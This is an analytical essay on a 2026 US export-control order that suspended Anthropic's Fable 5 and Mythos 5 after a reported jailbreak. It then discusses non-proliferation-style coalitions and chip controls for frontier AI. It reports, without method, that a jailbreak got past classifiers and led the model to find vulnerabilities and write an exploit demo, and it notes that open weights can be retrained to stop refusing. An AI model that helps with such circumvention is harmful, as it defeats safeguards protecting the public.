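Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that appeared to seek help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations, for use in defending computer systems. In Dawn's copy of a Reuters report, which the Miami Herald ran as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company says that the government tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

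Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently called the administration about it on Thursday, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

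At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national, including its own employees, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Within hours Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models running.

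### How using a model could count as an export

BIS usually restricts exports by publishing a rule. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a licence, effective immediately. BIS had already used such letters to block chip sales to China.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions Lutnick cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Lutnick used them to restrict Canadians and Danes as well, and didn't explain which military-intelligence use the models would serve. He could have tried the Diffusion Rule's licence for closed weights, but BIS had stopped enforcing it and has since repealed it.

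To restrict foreigners inside the United States, Lutnick relied on the idea of a deemed export. Suppose an Indian engineer on a work visa in Seattle reads the secret design of a controlled engine. Legally, her employer has exported the design to India and needs the same licence it would need to post the drawings there. If she were a permanent resident, she wouldn't count as a foreign person and her employer wouldn't need a licence. The order therefore divided Anthropic's researchers by immigration status.

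A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. Anthropic engineers who work with the model weights may receive the technology itself, but ordinary users don't, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and users receive only the model's answers. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government could treat some answers, such as information needed to carry out a cyberattack, as controlled technology. That argument wouldn't cover harmless answers, so to justify a total ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous ones.

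Harvard Law Review doubts that access alone counts as a release. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government would probably point to distillation, in which a company asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this.

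But the deemed-export rule already exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, access to a model shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible. That seems right for someone who asks ten questions a day, but less convincing for an account that sends millions.

Congress seems to have shared the doubt. Rozenshtein notes that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 because export controls hadn't traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online. On 18 June, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked Commerce whether it had followed the public notice process the law requires for emerging technology. A company called Legion Legaltech sued five days later.

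### Why Anthropic couldn't separate its users

Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but not their citizenship, and an American driving licence usually doesn't show citizenship either. To keep serving Americans, the company would have had to collect passports, birth certificates or residence papers from a very large number of them.

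Even then, it would have checked only people with their own accounts. Many others reach a model through another company's software. If a Texan company sells a coding assistant built on Fable 5, Anthropic sees that company's account but not the Brazilian contractor who typed the request. If the assistant works overnight and sends the results to a team in Poland, it isn't obvious whose nationality Anthropic should check. National Law Review also warned that some business software automatically adopts the newest model, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without choosing to.

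Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* (2026) points out that officials had designed export licences for separate transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another. A licence suits a crate of chips, which has one buyer and can be held while officials check that buyer, but someone using a chatbot expects an answer in seconds.

With a few months' notice, Anthropic could probably have built an identity check like those that banks use. But it would have been a weak defence against the people Lutnick feared, and honest foreigners would have been the easiest to keep out. A foreign intelligence agency can steal an American's account or pay an American company to pass on its requests. The order also did not bar American criminals from using the same jailbreak.

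### The government's fear and Anthropic's reply

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models as the reason for the order, according to the Miami Herald. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein's summary. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, he said, and reluctantly imposed the controls after it refused.

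Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the demonstration had revealed a few minor, previously known software weaknesses that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company thought that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard were applied generally.

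Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. The jailbreak had led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that GPT-5.5, its own older Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, Chinese intelligence could already get everything this jailbreak offered from a Chinese model.

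Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but the government could easily have repeated them. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The order is easier to defend if judged by what officials knew on the first evening. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. If a jailbreak might have opened up everything Mythos 5 could do, a few days without the model was a minor loss by comparison. But that argument supports a short suspension for all users better than a ban on foreigners. Officials may have used a nationality test simply because export law gave them a quick way to restrict foreigners,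 and they had no comparable process for withdrawing a dangerous model from everyone.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Martijn Rasser (2026) wants the government to evaluate models in a standard way and apply remedies in proportion to what it finds. Anthropic wanted something similar. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

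Some people suspected favouritism. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. But hostility to Anthropic probably doesn't fully explain the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI in late June to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners.

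### How access returned

Lutnick began to relax the order on 26 June. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026), Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign staff and to a list of organisations and their foreign employees. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) found that all the organisations were American. So a French engineer could use Mythos 5 if she worked for a listed American company, but not if she was defending her own government's computers. A short list of known organisations is much easier to check than the public, which may explain why the model with fewer safeguards came back first.

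On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the company had agreed to look for security risks and report them, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Anthropic also promised officials early access to important new models and a share of its computing power for their research.

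The law does not require a company to get the government's permission before releasing a frontier model, although Transformer concluded that companies now need it. An executive order of 2 June had asked companies to voluntarily submit models for testing 30 days before release. But a company that has watched a rival lose its best model overnight will probably think carefully before refusing.

Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic said at the end of June that it was still working with the government to extend access to its international partners. In the second half of July, National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* still described the model as limited to approved American institutions.

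### How people outside the United States responded

The order treated allies and rivals alike. Chris McGuire, who had worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, complained on ChinaTalk that Canadians couldn't use the models while loopholes still let China get the chips to make similar ones. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards, but three days after the launch its British staff could no longer use the model. The European Union lost access to Mythos within days of getting an offer that had taken weeks to negotiate.

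Ordinary users lost relatively little. A student in Lagos who used Fable 5 for chemistry could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. Computer security teams had more reason to worry, since they need to find weaknesses before attackers do. Reuters, in a report republished by iTnews, said more than 80 security executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

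At the G7 summit that month, with Trump at the table, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that rely on them. Governments there also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give certain countries access to the most advanced models. Such a scheme would help Macron, but Chatham House expected it to increase fears elsewhere of a growing gap in cybersecurity.

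American companies had a similar complaint. The administration had a programme to promote American AI abroad, and an industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to products that Washington might disable (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

Some of those customers could choose Chinese models instead. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models processed about 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, while Fable 5 was unavailable. American government evaluators judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. But Chinese models were already spreading before the order, so it may have had little to do with how many foreigners chose them. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown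 nearly tenfold or more since January 2025, and many developers choose Chinese models because they are cheap.

Building an independent model is much harder. National Law Review estimates that the United States and China together hold about 90% of frontier computing power, and many national projects start from an American or Chinese model. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its main national model to Qwen.

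Relying on China is also risky. Tom Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that in July Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI that could include open-weight models. Such restrictions might stop foreigners from getting the next version of Qwen, but their existing copies would still work.

### When companies choose who gets in

Anthropic had itself restricted an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, and never planned to release it generally because it was so good at finding security weaknesses. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic let the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies use the model to find and repair flaws in their systems. The programme also had foreign partners, and the European Union spent weeks negotiating for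 access.

A company can add a foreign partner by signing an agreement, without waiting for a government licence. Glasswing also helped some people who had no access to the model. If a browser maker repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, whatever country they live in. But this doesn't help with software that only one country uses, such as its tax system. For that, the country's government needs the model or someone willing to run it on its behalf.

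OpenAI tried a narrower restriction in September. It began offering its GPT-6 Astra model to ChatGPT subscribers but limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI plans to give more people access to the full capabilities through a programme called Daybreak.

| Case in 2026 | Who decided | Who could use it |
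|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | A few dozen organisations and the US government |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Commerce Department | Legally, Americans and permanent residents; in practice, no customers |
| Mythos 5, 26 June | Commerce Department | Listed American organisations, including foreign staff |
| GPT-5.6, late June | OpenAI, at the government's request | A small group of trusted partners |
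| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions, September | OpenAI | A small group of testers |

Of these, the Astra restriction burdens ordinary people the least. A teacher in Peru loses nothing she would have used, and she doesn't have to prove her nationality. But the restriction depends on the public version's safeguards, and the June dispute was about whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough. A company's choice also may not be entirely its own. In the GPT-5.6 case, OpenAI reportedly let the government approve some of its customers.

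### Why an order can't recall published weights

Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 because it alone held the weights. If it had published them on 9 June, people worldwide could have downloaded copies before Lutnick wrote his letter. Anthropic could then have taken down its own copy, but not theirs. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Joe Khawam, 2026) makes the point that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

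The safeguards would also have been much weaker. Fable 5's classifiers ran on Anthropic's servers, so a downloaded copy could run without them. Users can also train a model further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns. American export law has an exemption for widely disseminated software, so a government that wanted to require export licenses for published weights would first have to address that exemption.

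Khawam thinks export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. One possibility is to act before a company publishes a model's weights, while it still holds the only copy. Washington could do this with an American company, but it has no such power over a Chinese company whose weights are in Hangzhou.

Another possibility is to restrict the chips that people need to run the model. Take a very large open-weight model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model requires:

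1,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 12.5, or 13 chips

Running one copy, with some room for the calculations, would take 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000. Most individuals couldn't afford that, but an intelligence agency or a well-funded criminal group could. MIRI's draft treaty wouldn't require the owner to register them. Under BIS's November rule, a foreign data centre can rent almost 758 H100s to a Chinese company without needing a licence under that test, which is enough to run 47 copies. Chip controls can limit how many people a published model serves at once and make it harder to train a better one, but they are unlikely to keep a determined government from running a single copy.

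## Sharing AI within a group of countries, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation

The foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 had no say in the order and got nothing in return. By contrast, most countries have agreed to go without nuclear weapons under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty lets five countries keep theirs and offers the others civilian nuclear technology in exchange. Several people have proposed a similar bargain for AI, in which a group of countries would build the strongest systems and share the benefits with countries that accept the group's rules.

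### The nuclear bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The definition covers the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Under Article II, every other member promises not to make nuclear weapons or accept them from anyone.

In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, with attention to the needs of developing countries. Under Article VI, all members agree to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

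The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects member countries without nuclear weapons, but Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five members allowed to have them to accept inspections. Members may not sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless inspectors can check what happens to the material. A country that refuses inspections therefore loses this trade, and most of the AI proposals copy this link between inspections and trade.

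The treaty has probably helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but CNAS (2024) counted only nine that did, compared with 32 that ran nuclear power plants. American alliances also helped, since Japan and West Germany had less need for their own bombs under American protection.

The five have done less well on their promise to negotiate disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five has given up its weapons, and Article VI sets no deadline. The other members lost some leverage in 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, and each of the five can veto any amendment.

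Leaving a country without frontier AI would harm its people more than leaving it without nuclear weapons. Patients and schoolchildren in Kenya are no worse off because the country has no bomb, but they could benefit from frontier AI. Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate in AI. Engineers can separate most civilian nuclear work from weapons work because power stations usually run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while a bomb needs about 90%, but the same AI model can help people design both vaccines and viruses.

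### India's 34 years outside nuclear trade

India never signed the NPT, which it considered discriminatory. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. A 1978 American law cut off fuel for the American-built power station at Tarapur, near Mumbai, because India wouldn't open all its nuclear sites to inspectors. In 1992 the suppliers made opening all sites to inspectors a condition of new sales.

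India then had to build most of its reactors itself, largely by adapting a Canadian design. It had planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but had less than 3,000. Shortages of money and poor management were also to blame. By 2008 India's mines couldn't supply enough uranium, and its reactors were running at about half capacity even though the country had frequent power cuts. Most households probably felt little effect, because nuclear power supplied only about 3% of India's electricity, but few of them had any say in the decision to test a bomb.

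The exclusion ended because the United States wanted India as a partner, partly to balance China. In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed that India would separate its civilian reactors from its weapons programme and open them to inspectors. The suppliers exempted India in September 2008, after the United States put heavy pressure on the doubters. India could then import uranium, and its reactors were soon running at nearly 80% of capacity. It kept its weapons and still hasn't joined the treaty.

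India's case suggests that a large country can wait out its exclusion until a powerful government wants better relations with it, though that may take decades. Pakistan asked for the same exemption and didn't get it. The deal was also unfair to countries such as South Africa, which had dismantled its bombs and joined the NPT to gain the access that India received while keeping its bombs.

### Inspected countries and a joint project

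The AI proposal closest to the NPT is *Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and keep high-risk systems away from non-members. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, but most countries that accepted the rules could join. Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, and members would evaluate each other. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing frontier chips and models.

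A country outside the agreement could therefore regain access by changing its policy. O'Keefe leaves open whether an autocracy could join, which matters a great deal to people in China, Vietnam or Saudi Arabia. He also admits that governments might be more lenient with their own military AI than with private companies. The nuclear bargain has a similar weakness because it doesn't require inspections of the countries with the most dangerous technology.

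*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), a paper by a Cambridge researcher, proposes four institutions: national regulation of frontier AI, an international agency to monitor it, a Secure Chips Agreement and a joint project to train frontier models. Under the chip agreement, a country could buy large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had confirmed that the country regulated frontier AI properly. The rule would not affect phones and office computers, because these chips are only about one in 400,000 of all chips. MIRI's draft treaty, by contrast, would let members delay sales of phones and office computers as well.

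Belfield thinks the agreement would have more force than a one-off embargo because chips go out of date too quickly for a country to buy a ten-year supply and then break the rules. To stop smuggling, makers would give each chip an identity number and eventually build in a way to check its location. A signal in an optical cable travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a message within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the sender. Chips might also need a regularly renewed digital certificate, without which they would slow down or stop. This requirement would disable a stolen chip, but a government that controlled the certificates could also disable a member country's hospital computers.

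The joint project Belfield proposes would bring together the United States, its liberal democratic allies and the leading Western companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid different amounts and received different levels of access. The American government would make the final decisions, but partners could object or leave. As the project grew, chipmakers might sell their newest chips to it first or even exclusively. Private companies would then be unable to train frontier models on their own, even though no law would forbid it.

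Belfield would keep China out of the project because of espionage, but he suggests reassuring it by sharing redacted safety tests and risk assessments. He argues that his chip agreement is fairer to China than current export controls because it gives China a way to regain access. That is true in principle, though China would have to satisfy an agency whose first members would probably be American allies.

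In a footnote, Belfield says there is a moral case for sharing the project's benefits with countries in the global South that are outside it, because everyone bears some of the risk. But he observes that many international agreements are exchanges, and he leaves the question of what those countries could offer in return to later research.

### Democracies, superpowers and rogue actors

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a coalition with a more political purpose. In a 2024 essay quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, he proposes that democracies use AI to gain military superiority ("the stick") and offer its benefits ("the carrot") to countries that support them. The coalition would grow until its adversaries were isolated and had good reason to stop competing in exchange for the same benefits.

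Belfield and O'Keefe ask a country to regulate AI, but Amodei also asks it to support a strategy of promoting democracy. An autocratic government might accept safety inspections, but it would be unlikely to support a strategy meant to replace it. Its people would then miss out on the shared benefits because of a government they couldn't vote out. Amodei has since kept to the general idea. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wants democracies to share supply chains and deny them to adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. At the G7 summit that month, he proposed that the coalition cover access to frontier models and trade in chips and exclude China, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for an American-led coalition.

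Anthropic makes the main moral argument for such a coalition. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish the rest, some of whom refuse. AI could do this work without them, so an authoritarian lead in AI could make repression much harder to end. This argument is a serious reason to care who leads, even though Anthropic would also gain from rules that exclude Chinese competitors. The argument supports restricting AI access for security services more clearly than for students and hospitals.

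*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes different approaches to rival superpowers and smaller threats. It would use non-proliferation against "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would track chips and protect model weights from theft, while companies would screen out malicious users. China could cooperate on all of this because, like the United States, it does not want terrorists to build biological weapons.

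The superpowers would restrain each other by threatening sabotage. If one seemed close to using AI to dominate the rest, another could disrupt its training run with a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as a promising alternative to a race but warns that it could lead to war. If data centres became very hard to sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike on a country with nuclear weapons.

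### Pax Silica

The United States has already built a group of this kind, though its aim is to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to finished chips. It signed the Pax Silica declaration on 12 December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). The National (2026) reported 24 member countries by late June. India had joined by then. The European Commission has also signed for the European Union, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

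The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes Pax Silica's aim as a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China on supply chains. Unlike O'Keefe's members, these countries don't have to regulate frontier AI. Nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration in June that commits them to policies favoring growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Pax Silica therefore has the supply chain that a non-proliferation agreement would need, but not the safety rules.

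It is also unclear what members gain or what outsiders lose. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers see a "club" whose members could block others' access to key parts of the chip supply chain. But membership hasn't guaranteed access. Singapore signed on the first day, and eleven months later BIS made it one of the five countries that need a licence for advanced chips. Britain also signed on the first day, yet British safety testers lost access to Fable 5 under the June order. The European Union signed on 25 June and was still hoping to negotiate access to Mythos about a week later, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

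The proposals and Pax Silica compare as follows:

| Plan | Who is in | What outsiders get | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | The United States and democratic allies, then most countries that accept the rules | A chance to join, but no frontier chips until then | Inspections, expulsion and loss of chips |
| Belfield's chip agreement | Countries with inspected rules for frontier AI | No large purchases of the best chips until they comply | Chip registry, audits and perhaps remote switches |
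| Belfield's joint project | The United States, liberal democratic allies and companies | No firm promise | Priority or exclusive rights to new chips |
| Amodei | Democracies | Benefits in return for supporting the coalition | Military superiority and chip controls |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Any state willing to act against rogue actors | Nothing for rogue actors | Chip tracking, security and the threat of sabotage |
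| Pax Silica | 24 countries in June 2026 | No stated terms | Members' control of parts of the supply chain |

### What a group could share

O'Keefe says richer members could provide cheap access to models, help with adapting them to local needs, computing power reserved for running them, training for local experts, and cash. He wants the recipients to help design the programme from the start, since a country with good engineers and no chips needs something different from a country with few engineers. Belfield mentions that France's national AI commission proposed a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries.

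Access to a finished model is probably the cheapest useful thing to share. Suppose that 10 million people in a country each get five answers a day, averaging 500 tokens, and that one H100 produces 1,000 tokens a second with a medium-sized model:

10,000,000 × 5 × 500 = 2.5 × 10^10 tokens a day, or about 290,000 a second

290,000 ÷ 1,000 = 290 chips

Demand varies over the day, so the service might need 900 chips. At $2 an hour each, they would cost about $16 million a year, or $1.60 per user. The largest models might cost ten times as much to run. Many people would also still need a phone, a connection and a model that works well in their language. But a coalition that can afford frontier training could easily pay for basic access.

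The NPT offers a precedent for pricing access to AI. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives. Under Article V, countries without nuclear weapons were to get this service at the lowest possible price, excluding the cost of research. An AI coalition could likewise charge poor countries only what it costs to run a model. Nobody ever provided the explosions, because they turned out to be impractical, but the pricing rule still makes sense.

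A donor can share AI more safely if it can withdraw it later. It can easily cut off online access if a recipient breaks the rules, but this leaves the recipient dependent on the donor's goodwill. A recipient given model weights could leave the agreement and keep them. O'Keefe therefore wants benefits that help the recipient without rewarding it for leaving. Belfield would send weights only to licensed organisations under monitoring. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and sends fuel to power stations, although weights, unlike fuel, can be copied.

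Giving coalition members the weights of older models, say two years old, might be a good compromise. A member would keep a useful tool that nobody could switch off, even if it fell out with Washington, and would gain little that it couldn't get from open-weight models. Its people would still be behind the frontier.

### Why the promises might fail

The IAEA's programme to spread civilian nuclear technology relies on voluntary contributions of about €100 million a year to serve roughly 150 countries. It has helped hospitals set up radiotherapy, for example, but O'Keefe notes that some people in the global South feel such programmes have fallen well short of their aims.

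The sharing of Covid vaccines went wrong more quickly. COVAX, the international scheme to distribute them, aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 and delivered less than half. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and India stopped exports when its own epidemic worsened. Running an AI model takes scarce chips, so in a shortage a government could also put its own country first, because it would find it hard to explain to voters why foreigners should have the chips before them. American officials already have to refuse sales of H200 chips to China if those sales would leave fewer chips for American customers.

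An excluded country might also find it hard to respond to a broken promise. Under the NPT, a member can leave with three months' notice and start a weapons programme, and the other members know this. A country that had bought few advanced chips for ten years couldn't credibly threaten to start a frontier AI programme. O'Keefe expects AI to give an advantage to the countries that develop it first and to make it harder for others to catch up. If so, an excluded country would lose bargaining power each year while coming to depend more on the coalition's promises.

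A coalition could make its promises firmer by paying into an independent fund in advance, or by placing reserved chips in several countries so that no single government could cut off access to them. Recipients could also ask for a fixed share of computing power instead of a promise of the "fullest possible" exchange. These measures would limit the coalition's power over recipients, which may be why most proposals leave them vague.

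### How large the American lead is

Supporters of chip denial say it gives the United States and its allies time, either to make AI safe before rivals catch up or to negotiate a treaty from a strong position. Their case therefore depends partly on how many months the lead lasts.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks, ranged from four to 14 months. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute cited outside estimates that put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Those estimates don't compare countries directly, but most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. American government evaluators later found a gap of about six months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese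 model.

These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release, so the real American lead may at times have been longer than it appeared from public models. A Chinese company could also be holding back a model. Benchmarks also don't measure how many people a country can serve, which China's shortage of chips probably affects more than the ability of its best model.

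A simple calculation shows how chips might translate into time. Suppose that the computing power for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, for a combined gain of twelve times. A 2025 survey of large AI clusters by Epoch found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of five. If both sides grow equally fast and know the same methods, China reaches the current American level after:

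log 5 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.65 years, or about 8 months

This is close to the measured gap, though the match may be partly luck. With a tenth of America's computing power, China would be about 11 months behind, and with a twentieth, about 14. Each halving of China's computing power adds only a little over three months to its lag. Controls would achieve more if they stopped China's computing power from growing, because America's lead would then grow every year.

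### Whether the time would go to safety or a treaty

Chip controls seem to hold back Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem but that the ban on advanced chips was. A gap of seven months could leave time for a lot of safety testing.

But most American companies worry at least as much about each other. One that waits five months may fall behind an American rival, which export controls don't slow. Belfield's joint project would partly solve this by combining the competitors. Without such a project or a law, each company has to decide alone how much of the lead to give up by waiting. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. President Trump wants to encourage superintelligence, so his government is unlikely to make companies wait longer.

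Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, rejects the whole strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He argues that it is flawed and against American security interests whatever one's ethics or geopolitical preferences, mainly because nobody knows how to control the systems the coalition would be racing to build. Whoever won the race would therefore lose control of them. This argument is convincing against a coalition that simply races ahead, but weaker against O'Keefe's version, in which members accept safety rules before they get chips.

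Seven months is also very little time to negotiate a treaty. In 1961 the United Nations General Assembly called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the NPT came into force in 1970. Belfield points out that governments did not agree on the IAEA's model for inspections until 13 years after the agency was founded. The United States and China could agree on a temporary freeze much faster if something frightened them both. With a lead, the United States would be less afraid of China cheating during a freeze, but it might also be less willing to accept one.

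### Does denial help or hinder a ban?

A ban needs control of the chip supply, and export controls help to preserve it. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could make a halt effective even if some countries stayed out. The treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site would let only members own chips that could, if unsupervised, lead to superintelligence. If every country could accumulate unlimited chips, inspectors would later have far more to find.

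But denying chips to countries outside the coalition may also lead to chip factories that the coalition doesn't control. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, even if Huawei's chips are worse, and that gives Huawei the money to improve them. China's third state fund for the chip industry, set up in 2024 after the American controls, raised 344 billion yuan, about as much as the first two combined. O'Keefe concedes that his plan would be much weaker if China built its own advanced chip industry and remained outside the coalition.

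But China set up its first chip fund in 2014, eight years before the American restrictions on AI chips. In written testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, argued that Beijing wants to be independent of foreign suppliers while making other countries depend on Chinese ones. On that view, selling China more chips wouldn't persuade it to stop developing its own. Anthropic has long campaigned for chip controls, but the dates support Chhabra's point that the controls didn't create China's ambition, though they may well have made it more urgent.

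A ban on chip exports sends customers to Huawei, while a ban on exporting ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines makes it harder for Huawei's suppliers to meet that demand. A determined country can still make progress without the best equipment. After the United States refused in the 1980s to sell India one of the most powerful Cray supercomputers, India built its own, the PARAM 8000, by 1991, but it never became a major competitor in the field. China has far more money and engineers, so it will probably get further.

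Another side effect, Belfield writes, is that developers short of chips have a stronger reason to find ways of training with less computing power. DeepSeek published several such methods, and anyone can now use them, including a secret project trying to evade a ban.

The effect on trust is harder to judge. Chinese leaders who believe Washington wants to keep China behind will suspect a ban has the same purpose, and may fear that inspectors would pass on the locations of their data centres. Yet rivals have often signed arms agreements without trusting each other, and the United States signed them with the Soviet Union during the Cold War while denying it technology. A government that restricts technology can also offer to lift the controls in exchange for inspections and limits.

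Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran limited its enrichment of uranium and accepted inspections, and the other parties lifted sanctions. Three years later President Trump withdrew and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran then began to exceed them. Chinese leaders would surely want protection against a similar reversal, such as receiving advanced chips before closing any of their own factories. The United States would then have to worry that China might keep both the chips and the factories.

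## What governments have agreed, and what countries without frontier AI ask for

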